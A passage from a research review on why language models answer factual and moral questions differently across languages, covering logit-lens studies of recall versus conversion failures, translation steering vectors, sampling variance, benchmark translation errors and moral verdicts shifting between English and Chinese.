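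The comparison exaggerates the difference, because recall failures also lower the 21.3% figure. Among the 792 prompts where the right English answer ranked first at layer 21, the final reply was correct for 385, or 49%, which is much closer to 56.1%. The two figures still cover different sets of words, and those that rank first at layer 21 may be easier to translate. The model also failed to translate 44% of the answers when asked directly, so gaps in its vocabulary probably cause some of the conversion errors.

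Lu and colleagues then looked for the components responsible for the conversion. They corrupted the input, restored one component at a time to its normal state, and measured how much of the lost probability of the right answer came back. In layers 22 to 25, restoring a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, recovered 9.8% on average, while restoring an attention head recovered 2.7%. Feed-forward blocks in the late layers mattered most for both conversion and explicit translation.

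Within those blocks, the two tasks used partly different neurons. The average cosine similarity between their activation patterns was about 0.5, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that factual questions do not fully engage the model's best translation pathway. This is hard to judge without a baseline, because the translation prompts were in English and had a different format from the factual prompts. Some difference in activation would be likely even if both tasks used the same pathway.

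### A vector that prompts translation

To test the idea causally, Lu and colleagues averaged the last-token hidden states for translation prompts and for factual prompts, then took the difference:

$$\Delta^{\ell} = \bar h^{\ell}_{\text{translation}} - \bar h^{\ell}_{\text{recall}}$$

They added this translation vector to the hidden state at layer 21 during factual questions, using the same vector for all languages and relations. Some prompts had the right English answer at layer 21, and correct conversion in the table below is the share of these prompts that ended in the right reply.

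| Language of the question | Correct conversion, before | Correct conversion, with vector | Final accuracy, before | Final accuracy, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0% | 67.2% | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| Japanese | 34.5% | 57.9% | 6.5% | 19.5% |
| Korean | 40.4% | 69.0% | 10.5% | 24.2% |
| Spanish | 50.5% | 63.9% | 36.2% | 41.2% |
| French | 72.4% | 80.7% | 46.4% | 47.2% |

Average conversion across the five languages rose from 39.56% to 67.74%, while English accuracy fell slightly, from 61.3% to 58.9%. The linear shortcut and the recall vector also improved English, so among these interventions, this vector provides the best evidence of a problem specific to answering in another language.

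The averages give each language equal weight, although Chinese had only about 45 test prompts with the right English answer at layer 21. If every prompt counts equally, conversion rose from 49% to about 69%, a gain of 20 points instead of 28.

The conversion rate of zero in Chinese is also suspicious because the same model reaches 67% with a single added vector. Lu and colleagues expected the answer as the next token, so the translation vector, like the recall vector, may have helped partly by making the model answer immediately.

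The recall vector's effects also suggest that recall and conversion are less separate than the error counts imply. The vector acts at layer 3, long before conversion, yet it raised the Chinese conversion rate from zero to 59%. Adding the translation vector increased average accuracy outside English only from 39.4% to 41.2%. The two vectors therefore seem to correct much of the same problem.

Neither these vectors nor the shortcut changes the model's weights, unlike the training methods that von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) compare in *PolyFact*.

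### The translation barrier

The languages in these experiments are all fairly well represented in training data. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of languages and tests whether conversion causes most of the poor output in those with less data. The hypothesis is that models often compute the right content and then fail to express it in the target language.

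Bafna and colleagues had Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct translate single words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 target languages. They started from 400 English words, split equally among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and used Google Translate to collect accepted translations, including synonyms.

They applied the logit lens to the last ten layers. If any layer before the final one produced the right concept in any language other than the source, they counted the model as having understood the word. Let $A_{\text{mid}}$ be the share of words that pass this test and $A_{\text{final}}$ the share that the model translates correctly in its reply. The share of failures due to conversion is then

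$$\frac{A_{\text{mid}} - A_{\text{final}}}{1 - A_{\text{final}}}$$

For example, if the model understands 80% of the words but translates only 40% correctly, it fails on 60% of them. Conversion accounts for two-thirds of these failures, because the model loses 40% of all the words between understanding and translating them.

The table gives the average share over all the target languages.

| Source language | Aya-23-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
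|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 17.5% | 52.1% |

Aya often failed to interpret the Telugu words correctly, so there were few right answers to lose in conversion. Bafna and colleagues found that, excluding Telugu as a source and English as a target, conversion caused more than half of the failures in every language pair for Aya and in 90% of pairs for Llama. The share of failures caused by conversion was generally higher for target languages with less training data. It reached 91.1% for Spanish to Marathi in Llama and 82.3% for Spanish to Catalan in Aya.

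They also tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on four language pairs. It understood about as many words as the smaller version but converted more of them correctly. Conversion still caused a large share of its failures.

The grading probably makes these shares too high, especially for languages with little data. Google Translate supplied an average of 12.9 accepted answers per word in Russian, 2.3 in Marathi, 1.4 in Catalan and one in Amharic, so a correct synonym was more likely to count as wrong in Catalan than in Russian. The middle-layer test was much more lenient, because a match at any of nine layers in any of 35 languages was enough.

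The method also can't distinguish a failed conversion from a word the model never learned. The hypothesis covers both cases, so this matters less for it than for a comparison with Lu and colleagues, who showed that their model could translate many of the answers it had failed to give.

### Why the error counts differ

Wang and colleagues identify conversion as the main cause of inconsistency, while Lu and colleagues classify 78.3% of errors as failures of recall. Much of the apparent conflict arises because they study different errors. Wang and colleagues examine only questions that the model answers correctly in English, which excludes facts it doesn't know in either language. Lu and colleagues count every wrong answer outside English.

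Their data allow a rough correction. By the estimate in the previous section, at least about 550 of the 1,470 recall failures concern facts that the model gets right in English. There are 407 conversion failures. Restricting the count to facts known in English would raise the share of failures due to conversion from about 22% to at most 43%, so recall would still be the larger problem.

That figure depends on reading the English answer at layer 21. At layer 26, conversion failures make up about half of all errors, and nearly all of the 920 recall failures could involve facts that the model also gets wrong in English. Loose grading may explain part of this, but the choice of layer matters as much as the choice of questions.

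The models and prompts also differ. LLaMA2-7B answered 71% of KLAR's questions correctly, while Llama-3.2-3B completed only 21% of the unfinished sentences outside English. A prompt that ends in "The answer is:" makes the task clearer, which should leave fewer failures of recall. Word translation requires no factual recall, because the prompt already contains the concept. The large role that Bafna and colleagues find for conversion is therefore unsurprising, and their percentages do not estimate how often conversion causes factual errors.

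*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the KLAR researchers, tested how well models translate the subjects and answers of factual questions. Models that translated them better gave more consistent answers, and failures on either the subject or the answer often went with inconsistency. Adding the subject's English name to the prompt substantially improved both accuracy and consistency. This suggests that some errors begin with how the model processes the question, because help with the subject should have made little difference if every error arose while the model was converting a correct answer.

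### When the middle layers do not use English

All the counts that separate recall failures from conversion failures depend on finding the right answer in the middle layers. Lu and colleagues looked there only for English words. If their model had represented an answer in another language, or in a form that matches no word, they would have counted a conversion failure as a recall failure.

The translation-barrier results suggest that searching the middle layers only for English words could miss many correct answers. English accounted for only 30.7% of the correct middle-layer readings in Aya and 48.5% in Llama-3.1, and most of the rest were in other languages with plenty of training data. For instance, when Llama or Aya had to translate the Hindi word for "animal" into Turkish, one intermediate reading was the Korean word for "animal" with a Turkish plural ending.

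The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' BLOOM results, because a falling English rank is a less natural sign of conversion when a model's middle layers mix several languages. The researchers acknowledge that BLOOM's middle layers are harder to interpret, and they take their individual examples from LLaMA2.

Bayazit and colleagues compared the logit lens with their geometric probe. In the third quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, the lens still gave considerable weight to English, while the probe already favoured the prompt's language. In Apertus-8B, some states resembled those of a language other than the prompt's, but that language was almost never English. An English-based reading can therefore miss answers in one model and overstate the importance of English in another. The probe identifies only the language, so it can't show whether the missed answers were correct.

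### Choosing the language of the reply

Conversion can also leave a correct answer in the wrong language. A researcher who accepts only target-language words would grade that answer as wrong.

*LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model replied in the right language separately from how often it answered correctly. Qwen-3-32B was given questions in six languages from the exam-style test MMLU. When the instructions were in the same language as the question, the model replied in the right language 45% of the time and answered 52% of questions correctly. With English instructions, only 8% of its replies were in the right language, but accuracy rose to 61%. The model may have done better because it could answer in English, or because the English instructions were easier for it to follow.

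Fine-tuning only the final layers, which hold 3% to 5% of the model's parameters, raised the share of replies in the right language to over 98% without reducing accuracy. This is good evidence that those layers can control the language of the reply. It doesn't show that they cause wrong answers, because the reported improvement was in the language of the replies, not their accuracy.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) provides more direct evidence on timing, without relying on words read from the middle layers. Qian and Scherrer found sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They then copied the last token's hidden state from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied a state from a successful translation of a different sentence. The table gives the layer at which each kind of information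 first had an effect.

| Effect of copying the state | Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output switches to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| The sentence's content carries over | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| The output switches between closely related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

In Gemma, a state from an unrelated sentence switched the output to English at layer 16 just as well as one from the same sentence. One layer later, only the state from the same sentence improved the content. Other well-resourced languages in the Latin script behaved like English. This fits with what Dumas and colleagues found in LLaMA2, which selected Italian as the output language before it selected the concept. Most other target languages took effect only at layers 22 to 24 in Gemma.

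These results support a late conversion stage in three models, all newer than those in the KLAR study. But copying the last token's state at that stage often failed to change the output language. It switched Gemma's output from Khmer to Chinese in 44% of cases, and from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish in only 12%. Qian and Scherrer note that other tokens, or several layers together, may carry the missing information. The linear shortcut, the translation vector and most of the logit-lens readings use only the last token, so they could miss part of the process that determines the output word.

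## Random sampling and measurement error in the language gap

Recall failures and conversion failures both imply that something goes wrong inside the model in the target language. But a model can also name different cities in English and Hindi because each reply is a random draw. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the gap between languages arises in roughly this way. (The paper, revised in 2026, first appeared as *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint*.) According to the paper, the model usually favours the same answer in both languages but is less confident of it in the target language, so its replies vary more in that language.

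### The same top answer with less confidence

Piratla and colleagues treat a model as if it held one score, or logit, for each possible answer to a question. The scores apply to whole answers regardless of language, so "Ottawa" counts as one answer whether the model writes it in English or in Hindi. The probability of answer $k$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\alpha z_k}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha z_j}}$$

$z$ contains the model's relative preferences, and $\alpha$ sets their strength. A large $\alpha$ puts nearly all the probability on the top answer, and a small $\alpha$ spreads it out. The team calls an error unbiased if the target language has the same $z$ as the source language but a smaller $\alpha$, and biased if it has a different $z$ with a different top answer.

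Suppose the possible answers to the question about Canada's capital are Ottawa, Toronto and Montreal.

| Logits | Ottawa | Toronto | Montreal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: (4, 2, 0) | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Hindi, same top answer: (2, 1, 0) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Hindi, different top answer: (1, 2, 0) | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% |

If the top answer is the same, one English reply and one Hindi reply agree with probability

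$$0.867 \times 0.665 + 0.117 \times 0.245 + 0.016 \times 0.090 \approx 0.61$$

If the top answers differ, the same calculation gives 29% agreement. A researcher can instead sample several replies in each language and keep the most common one, breaking ties at random. If the top answers are the same, agreement then rises to 74% with three replies per language and 92% with ten. If they differ, agreement falls to 20% and then 7%, and approaches zero as the number of replies grows. Repeated sampling can therefore show whether two languages share a top answer, which a single pair of replies cannot do.

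Two Hindi replies sampled from the logits (2, 1, 0) agree only 51% of the time, so 61% agreement across languages is not low by comparison. Without this baseline, a researcher could mistake ordinary sampling variation for an effect of language.

Language still matters in the unbiased case. The model answers "Ottawa" 87% of the time in English and 67% in Hindi, a gap of 20 points. "Unbiased" refers only to the source-language answer, which may itself be wrong. If the top answer in both languages were Toronto, voting would make the model answer more consistently but also make it wrong more often.

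Piratla and colleagues also derive a minimum for confidence in the target language, meaning the probability of the top answer. If $c$ is the confidence in the source language, $\gamma$ is the ratio of the target $\alpha$ to the source $\alpha$, and $m$ is the number of possible answers, then in the unbiased case

$$\text{target confidence} \ge \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)^{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1-c}{c}\right)^{\gamma}}$$

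In the example, the minimum is 64%, just below the actual 67%. The formula implies that answers the model is nearly certain of in the source language should also dominate in the target language. The team did find that agreement rose with source-language confidence. However, storing facts separately for each language could produce the same pattern, because a model might learn a very common fact well in every language.

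The minimum is also low when there are many possible answers. It is only 12% with 1,000 possible answers, a source confidence of 95% and a $\gamma$ of one half. A model that gave its most likely answer in only one reply out of eight would seem to a user not to know it. Low confidence and weak recall may therefore be the same problem.

### Why temperature zero is not a clean test

Temperature is a setting that divides the logits before the model converts them into probabilities. Setting it to zero gives greedy decoding, which removes the randomness but may not reveal the model's top answer in each language, because temperature acts on individual tokens rather than whole answers.

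At temperature zero, a model picks the most probable token at each step, including while it reasons before answering, so its final answer may not be the one it gives most often when sampled. Suppose a model starts one line of reasoning 40% of the time and always ends at 1986, and starts two others 30% of the time each and always ends at 1992. Sampling gives 1992 in 60% of replies, but temperature zero gives 1986 every time because the model always takes the most probable start.

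Piratla and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the year Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation, was established (1992). At the default temperature, the replies averaged 1991.7 with a spread of 8.4 years, but at temperature zero the model always answered 1986. For the draining of Lake Fucino in Italy (1878), the replies averaged 1875 at temperature 1 and were always 1870 at temperature zero. A repeatable answer may therefore not be the one the model gives most often, and a disagreement between two languages at temperature zero does not prove that their most common answers differ. This is why the team used repeated sampling instead.

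### Ten samples from five models

The main tests sampled ten replies to each question from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 at the default temperature. The questions came from ECLeKTic and the mixed-language version of MMLU.

ECLeKTic answers are free text, so Piratla and colleagues converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, they measured the distance between the average embedding of the source-language replies and that of the replies in the other 11 languages. They compared this with the typical distance between correct replies to the same question, which differ only in language and wording. For about 90% of questions, the distance fell within the uncertainty range of that typical distance.

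For MMLU, they compared how often the model chose each of the four options in the original and mixed-language versions. They estimated that about 95% of questions showed no systematic difference. On both tests, the distance between source and target shrank steadily as the number of samples grew.

Another experiment added translations of the question to the prompt, excluding any written in the source language's script. The table shows accuracy on ECLeKTic.

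| Model | Source language | Target languages | Gap in points | Gap with five translations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 49.0% | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.9% | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 58.6% | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 36.3% | 3.8 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% | 30.9% | 13.4 | 8.5 |

### How much the 90 to 95% estimate supports

The estimate is a share of all questions rather than of the gap, so it includes questions that a model answers correctly in every language, which add nothing to the gap. If 10% of questions had a different top answer in the target languages, and the model got all of them right only in the source language, they alone would create a gap of 10 points, about the size of the whole gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An estimate of 90% is therefore compatible with variance causing most of the gap or very little of it.

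The shrinking distances are also weaker evidence than they appear. For independent samples, the expected squared distance between two averages is

$$E\lVert \bar{x}_s - \bar{x}_t \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_s - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{n_t}$$

where $\mu$ is the true average in each language, $\sigma^2$ the spread around it and $n$ the number of samples. The last two terms shrink as $n$ grows, whether or not the true averages differ. The distance would therefore fall under either account, and only the level at which it settles can separate them.

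Averaging embeddings can hide a real disagreement. If ten target languages match the source and an eleventh, Japanese, consistently gives a different answer, the average moves only one eleventh of the distance from the source embedding to the Japanese one. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, just as equal numbers of replies giving 1982 and 2002 average to 1992 although none gives 1992. Two replies that differ only in a name or a digit may also have very similar embeddings. Script influenced the embeddings so much that Piratla and colleagues often had to skip the two largest directions of variation when plotting them.

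The MMLU estimate doesn't use embeddings, but it gives only partial weight to a disagreement. When the top options differ, the team scores the question by how much less often the model chooses the source's top option in the mixed version. In the Canada example, the case with different top answers would score 0.87 − 0.24, or about 0.62, instead of 1. Because each disagreement counts for less than 1, the share of questions with the same top option is at most 95% and probably lower.

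A better test used the questions whose answer is a year, which the team could grade by exact match. As the team combined more replies by voting, accuracy in the target languages rose until the gap with the source language was no longer statistically significant in three of four models. This is direct evidence that voting can reduce the gap. But these questions make up about 18% of ECLeKTic, or about 70 questions, which is too few to rule out a remaining gap of several points.

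The experiment with added translations is harder to interpret because a translation gives the model new information, possibly including a more familiar spelling of a name, as well as another version of the prompt. In a separate test on Gemini 2.0 models, Piratla and colleagues inserted the source-language names into the target-language questions, which closed 60% to 70% of the gap. The model's lower confidence may come from unfamiliar spellings, in which case the wide spread of replies results from the problem with names described earlier. Translations also did not always help. When facts from Hebrew were asked about in Indonesian, or the reverse, adding five translations lowered GPT-5's score from 46.6% to 31.0%, though this subset is small.

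### Disagreements that voting does not remove

If the right answer is usually the top answer in every language, voting within one language should raise accuracy. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* contains such a test, on general facts in 13 languages:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One reply, reasoning in the language of the question | 62.1% |
| Vote among 13 replies, reasoning in the language of the question | 61.2% |
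| Vote among replies that reason in 13 different languages | 72.3% |
| Vote among 13 replies, with the model choosing the language each time | 75.0% |

Voting within the question's language did not help, so much of the error in this test seems to be stable rather than random. (Another way of combining the same 13 replies reached 64.0%.) For English questions, voting across languages also beat voting in English, 74.1% to 70.0%. That is hard to explain if the model's preferences in other languages are only less confident versions of its English ones. On some questions, its top answer in other languages is probably different and better.

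*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) separates questions that a model never answers correctly from those where it produces the right answer but a wrong one gets more votes. The study tested two models in three languages, including English and Japanese. It used votes from the other languages to help choose among answers the model had already given in the target language, which recovered 55% and 78% of the accuracy lost to wrong majorities.

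Tests of agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps using tools, provide further evidence that randomness alone does not explain the language gap. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) compared the sequences of actions that agents chose for the same task in different languages. They ran every task twice in each language to measure same-language agreement. Across Gemma-3-27B, Sarvam-M, Qwen3-235B and Llama-4-Maverick, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to zero raised same-language agreement from 0.70 to 0.84, but agreement between languages rose only from 0.60 to 0.61.

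If the languages differed only in confidence, removing randomness should have raised agreement between them too. Agreement between languages was also nearly flat across five temperatures from 0 to 1, so the result does not depend only on temperature zero. In two models, voting over repeated runs improved agreement within a language more than between languages. But these scores measure the steps an agent takes, not its final answer, and the tools were simulated. An agent could need different steps in two languages, such as an extra translation, and still reach the same answer.

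Variance probably explains many disagreements on factual questions, especially where a model's answers are already uncertain in the source language. But given the voting and agent results, it is unlikely to explain nearly all of them.

### Close answers from separately learned facts

A model can learn a fact separately in two languages and still give close answers, so the 90% estimate does not necessarily conflict with the low CLeq scores that Gaber and colleagues measured in pretraining.

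Suppose a model is trained on 500 Hindi texts and 10 Hebrew texts that date Kreeda Bharti to 1992, and it learns the fact independently from each set. It may favour 1992 in both languages but with much less confidence in Hebrew. Piratla and colleagues call this pattern unbiased, and it requires no sharing between languages.

Weak sharing could produce the same pattern. In the Persian experiment by Oji and colleagues, the transfer score under the strictest deletion was 39.9%, against 26.0% for guessing. The excess could come from reliable recall of about a fifth of the facts or from a slight preference for the right answer on many more. Repeated sampling could help distinguish the two.

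### When the test creates the disagreement

Some apparent disagreements come from the test itself. MGSM, a widely used set of 250 school mathematics problems, exists in English and ten professional translations. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025), models initially seemed much weaker outside English, even in French, which has plenty of training data.

Many of the errors came from the translations. The German version of a question about how many girls were not in the scouts left out the "not", and "5 less" became "5 times less". A model that solved the German problem correctly would get a different number and be marked wrong.

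The program that extracted the answers also made mistakes. French and German often use a dot where English uses a comma in large numbers. The program treated the dot as a decimal point and removed the zeros after it, so it read "2.000" (two thousand) as 2. It also failed on Bengali numerals. Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and the program, then tested the models again. The table gives the gap between accuracy in English and in the other language.

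| Model and language | Original gap in points | Corrected gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, French | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, French | 10.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 53.2 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Swahili | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Swahili | 22.0 | 18.4 |

Better number extraction raised GPT-5's French score from 80% to 90%, and correcting the questions added another 8.4 points. The remaining 1.2-point gap amounts to three questions. The Swahili gaps in the smaller models hardly changed, so extraction and question errors do not explain them.

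The team's method of finding faulty questions may make the strongest models look too consistent. They looked for translations that most strong models failed, had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate them, and repeated the process or reworded the English question until models could solve it. This could also have removed correctly translated questions that were harder in one language. The team also changed 22 of the English questions. This problem does not affect the improvement from number extraction. The team acknowledges that scores close to 100% also leave little room for a gap.

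*XLGoBench* (2026) avoids some of these problems by generating algorithmic tasks from templates. At low complexity, it found no significant differences between languages, which suggests that the translated templates were sound. Gaps appeared on harder versions and were largest in Tamil and Telugu.

Translation errors are common in other tests too. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied machine translations of three benchmarks into European languages. They used language models to mark errors, then compared eight other models' accuracy on marked and unmarked questions. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on questions with a marked error, after controlling for whether the model solved the English version. GPT-5.2, the best annotator, marked at least one error in 63% of questions, which implies an overall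 loss of about 4 points. These are correlations, and even GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with professional translators about where the errors were.

In one French question, the answer option "Wrong" was translated as "Faux", which means factually false, so a moral question became a factual one. Piratla and colleagues found similar problems with "Right" and "Wrong" when they checked MMLU questions whose answers still differed across languages after voting. They also found mistranslated names in ECLeKTic, so some of the 5% to 10% of questions they count as biased may be mistranslated.

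Parsing errors can also create false agreement. Mukherjee and colleagues could not extract any actions from 76% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, often because the model described its choice of tool in ordinary prose. Their similarity measure treated two runs with no extracted actions as identical, which gave this model the two highest raw consistency scores in the study. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the model's measured accuracy 26-fold, but its accuracy on replies that could be parsed hardly changed.

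### Sorting noise, artefacts and stable disagreement

A researcher who finds different answers in two languages can narrow down the cause from the replies alone, though not locate it inside the model:

1. **Check the wording.** Ask a fluent speaker to compare the two versions, paying particular attention to negations, quantities, names and answer labels. If the questions differ in meaning, correct them and start again.
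2. **Read the raw replies.** Count the unreadable replies separately for each language, and never treat two of them as agreement. Convert local numerals and number formats before grading.
3. **Sample repeatedly.** Collect at least ten replies per language at normal settings. Let $A_{ss}$ and $A_{tt}$ be the share of reply pairs that agree within each language, and $A_{st}$ the share that agree between languages. Then compute

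$$D = \frac{A_{ss} + A_{tt}}{2} - A_{st}$$

In the Canada example, $D$ is 0.03 when only confidence differs and 0.35 when the top answer differs. A value near zero suggests noise. Ten replies are few for a yes-or-no question, because a model that answers yes half the time in both languages will still show a difference of at least four replies out of ten in about 12% of comparisons. A disagreement therefore counts as stable only if each language keeps its own top answer in a new batch of samples. Rewording the question within one language is a further check. If two English wordings produce answers that differ as much as the English and Hindi answers do, the model is sensitive to wording, and the disagreement is not specific to language.

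## Moral verdicts that change with the language

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a dilemma in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. A model's verdict was against the parents when the story was in English and in their favor when it was translated into Chinese. Because moral dilemmas often have no agreed correct answer, a researcher can't simply grade such a change as an error.

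### The same dilemmas in English and Chinese

Li and colleagues tested 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on two sets of dilemmas. One set had 847 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they acted wrongly. The other had 1,048 stories adapted from CMoralEval, a Chinese benchmark. The models had to answer Y if the narrator had acted wrongly and N if not.

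The models were more lenient than people, and more lenient in Chinese than in English. Readers judged 54% of the Reddit authors to be in the wrong. The models blamed about 40% on average in English and 34% in Chinese. On the Chinese stories, they blamed an average of 33% in English and 29% in Chinese.

Part of this drop may come from the translations. When Li and colleagues retranslated the Reddit stories with Google Translate, the average drop shrank from 5.6 to 2.6 points. Four of the 13 models were also harsher in Chinese on the Reddit stories, as the table shows for three of them.

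| Model | "Wrong" verdicts in English | "Wrong" verdicts in Chinese | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 21B | 54.9% | 30.9% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.1% | 24.1% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 31.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.5% | 61.0% | 16.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 35.3% | 40.9% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 15.6% |

The last column gives the share of stories on which the English and Chinese verdicts differed. This share can be high even when the overall rates are close, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall rates. Claude's rate of "wrong" verdicts rose by only 2 points, but its verdict changed on nearly one story in six, becoming harsher on about 9% of stories and more lenient on 7%. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.68 between Claude's English and Chinese verdicts and 0.25 between Ernie's.

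Li and colleagues ran each prompt once, at temperature zero, and did not measure how often a verdict changes between two English wordings of the same story. Some of the changes between languages may therefore be due to wording rather than language.

They also told nine of the models which language to reason in, regardless of the story's language. On the Reddit stories, switching the reasoning language changed the overall share of "wrong" verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for switching the story language. But the two switches flipped about the same share of individual verdicts, 17.8% for the reasoning language and 18.3% for the story language. In a follow-up test on 13,017 pairs of replies, with the story language held fixed, 19.3% of verdicts flipped when the reasoning language changed. Among the pairs with the most similar reasoning and explanations, 2.9%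 still flipped.

### Severity or priorities

A model might reach different verdicts because it is stricter in one language, or because it gives weight to different considerations. To separate the two, Li and colleagues had language models rate how prominent values such as care, loyalty and authority were in each story. They then fitted a regression for every model and language condition:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{1-P(\text{wrong})} = \beta_0 + \sum_d \beta_d\, m_d$$

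Here $m_d$ is the prominence of value $d$ in the story, $\beta_d$ is that value's weight in the model's verdicts, and $\beta_0$ is the model's general severity. The order of the weights stayed similar across conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, but the severity often changed. Ernie's $\beta_0$ fell from 0.22 in English to −0.94 in Chinese. For a story in which no value stands out, this drop lowers the probability of a "wrong" verdict from 55% to 28%.

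In the follow-up test, 68% of the verdicts that flipped were more lenient when the models reasoned in Chinese, and 32% were harsher. Li and colleagues conclude that the models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese, but this can explain only part of the result, because a uniform change in severity would flip every verdict in the same direction.

The considerations also differ between replies to the same story. In one Reddit post, a woman had told her parents about her brother's secret daughter. The English reply condemned her for violating his privacy, while the Chinese reply excused her because she had acted out of concern for truth and responsibility in the family. Li and colleagues chose such cases for their large shifts in values, so the cases may not be typical. They do show that the reasoning about a particular story can reverse even when the average over hundreds of stories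 looks stable.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) used the Defining Issues Test, which scores how respondents evaluate 12 considerations for each dilemma rather than their verdicts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 35 in English and 29 in Chinese. GPT-4 had shown a similar drop, from about 56 to 49.

### Fit with people in six languages

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers more languages. Its 2026 revision tests 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Three of its four datasets are translations: MoralExceptQA and ETHICS from English, and CMoralEval from Chinese. For the fourth, UniMoral, people assigned labels independently in each language, and Farid and colleagues use 194 of its items per language.

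They scored the models with weighted F1, which combines the share of the labels a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. A score of 1 is perfect, and random guessing between two options gives about 0.5. The table shows the results on UniMoral.

| Language | Average F1 | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.63 | 0.41 to 0.82 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.35 to 0.79 |
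| Russian | 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.78 |
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.13 to 0.90 |
| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.79 |

Almost no model scored near the Hindi average. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.79 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.70, while the other 11 models scored 0.35 or less. Random guessing would score higher than those 11 did, so a different moral outlook is unlikely to explain their results. They may have given the same answer almost every time, or replied in a form that the grading program could not read. Qwen3.5-27B scored only 0.34 on these Hindi items but 0.89 on the Hindi version of the ETHICS questions about everyday morality, so it can make moral judgments in Hindi.

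Arabic scores also vary more between models than their average suggests. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.90 in both Arabic and English, and Llama-3.1-8B did better in Arabic (0.90) than in English (0.77).

### Agreement with people and agreement with itself

These F1 scores measure how well a model's verdicts match the labels given by each language's annotators, not whether those verdicts are the same across languages. If Russian and English speakers judge a case differently, a model that gives the same verdict in both languages must differ from one group. A model that matched each community's labels perfectly would score 1 in every language, but its verdicts would still change wherever the communities differ.

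In an appendix, Farid and colleagues report the share of items on which a model's verdicts differed between each pair of languages, combining all the models. On the datasets originally in English, verdicts in English differed from those in Spanish on 18% of items, Russian on 20% and Chinese on 21%. On CMoralEval, Chinese and English differed least, at 18%. On UniMoral, the differences among English, Spanish and Russian were only 9% to 13%.

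The UniMoral figures make the F1 gaps look quite different. If a model's verdicts in two languages differ on a share $d$ of the items, and the same labels apply in both, then

$$|\text{accuracy}_1 - \text{accuracy}_2| \le d$$

because every item with the same verdict counts equally in both languages. English and Russian verdicts differed on at most 13% of items, but their F1 scores differ by 18 points. F1 is not the same as accuracy, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that much of the gap comes from differences between the English and Russian labels, not from the models changing their verdicts.

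This argument requires the scenarios to be the same in both languages, and sources disagree about whether UniMoral's are. Farid and colleagues say that people wrote them independently in each language, in which case the pairwise figures would compare verdicts on different dilemmas. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, list UniMoral among the benchmarks that translate English scenarios directly.

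None of the pairwise figures include a correction for chance agreement. If a model called 75% of actions permissible in each language and its verdicts differed between the languages on 20% of all actions, kappa would be only about 0.47.

### Similar reasoning, different verdicts

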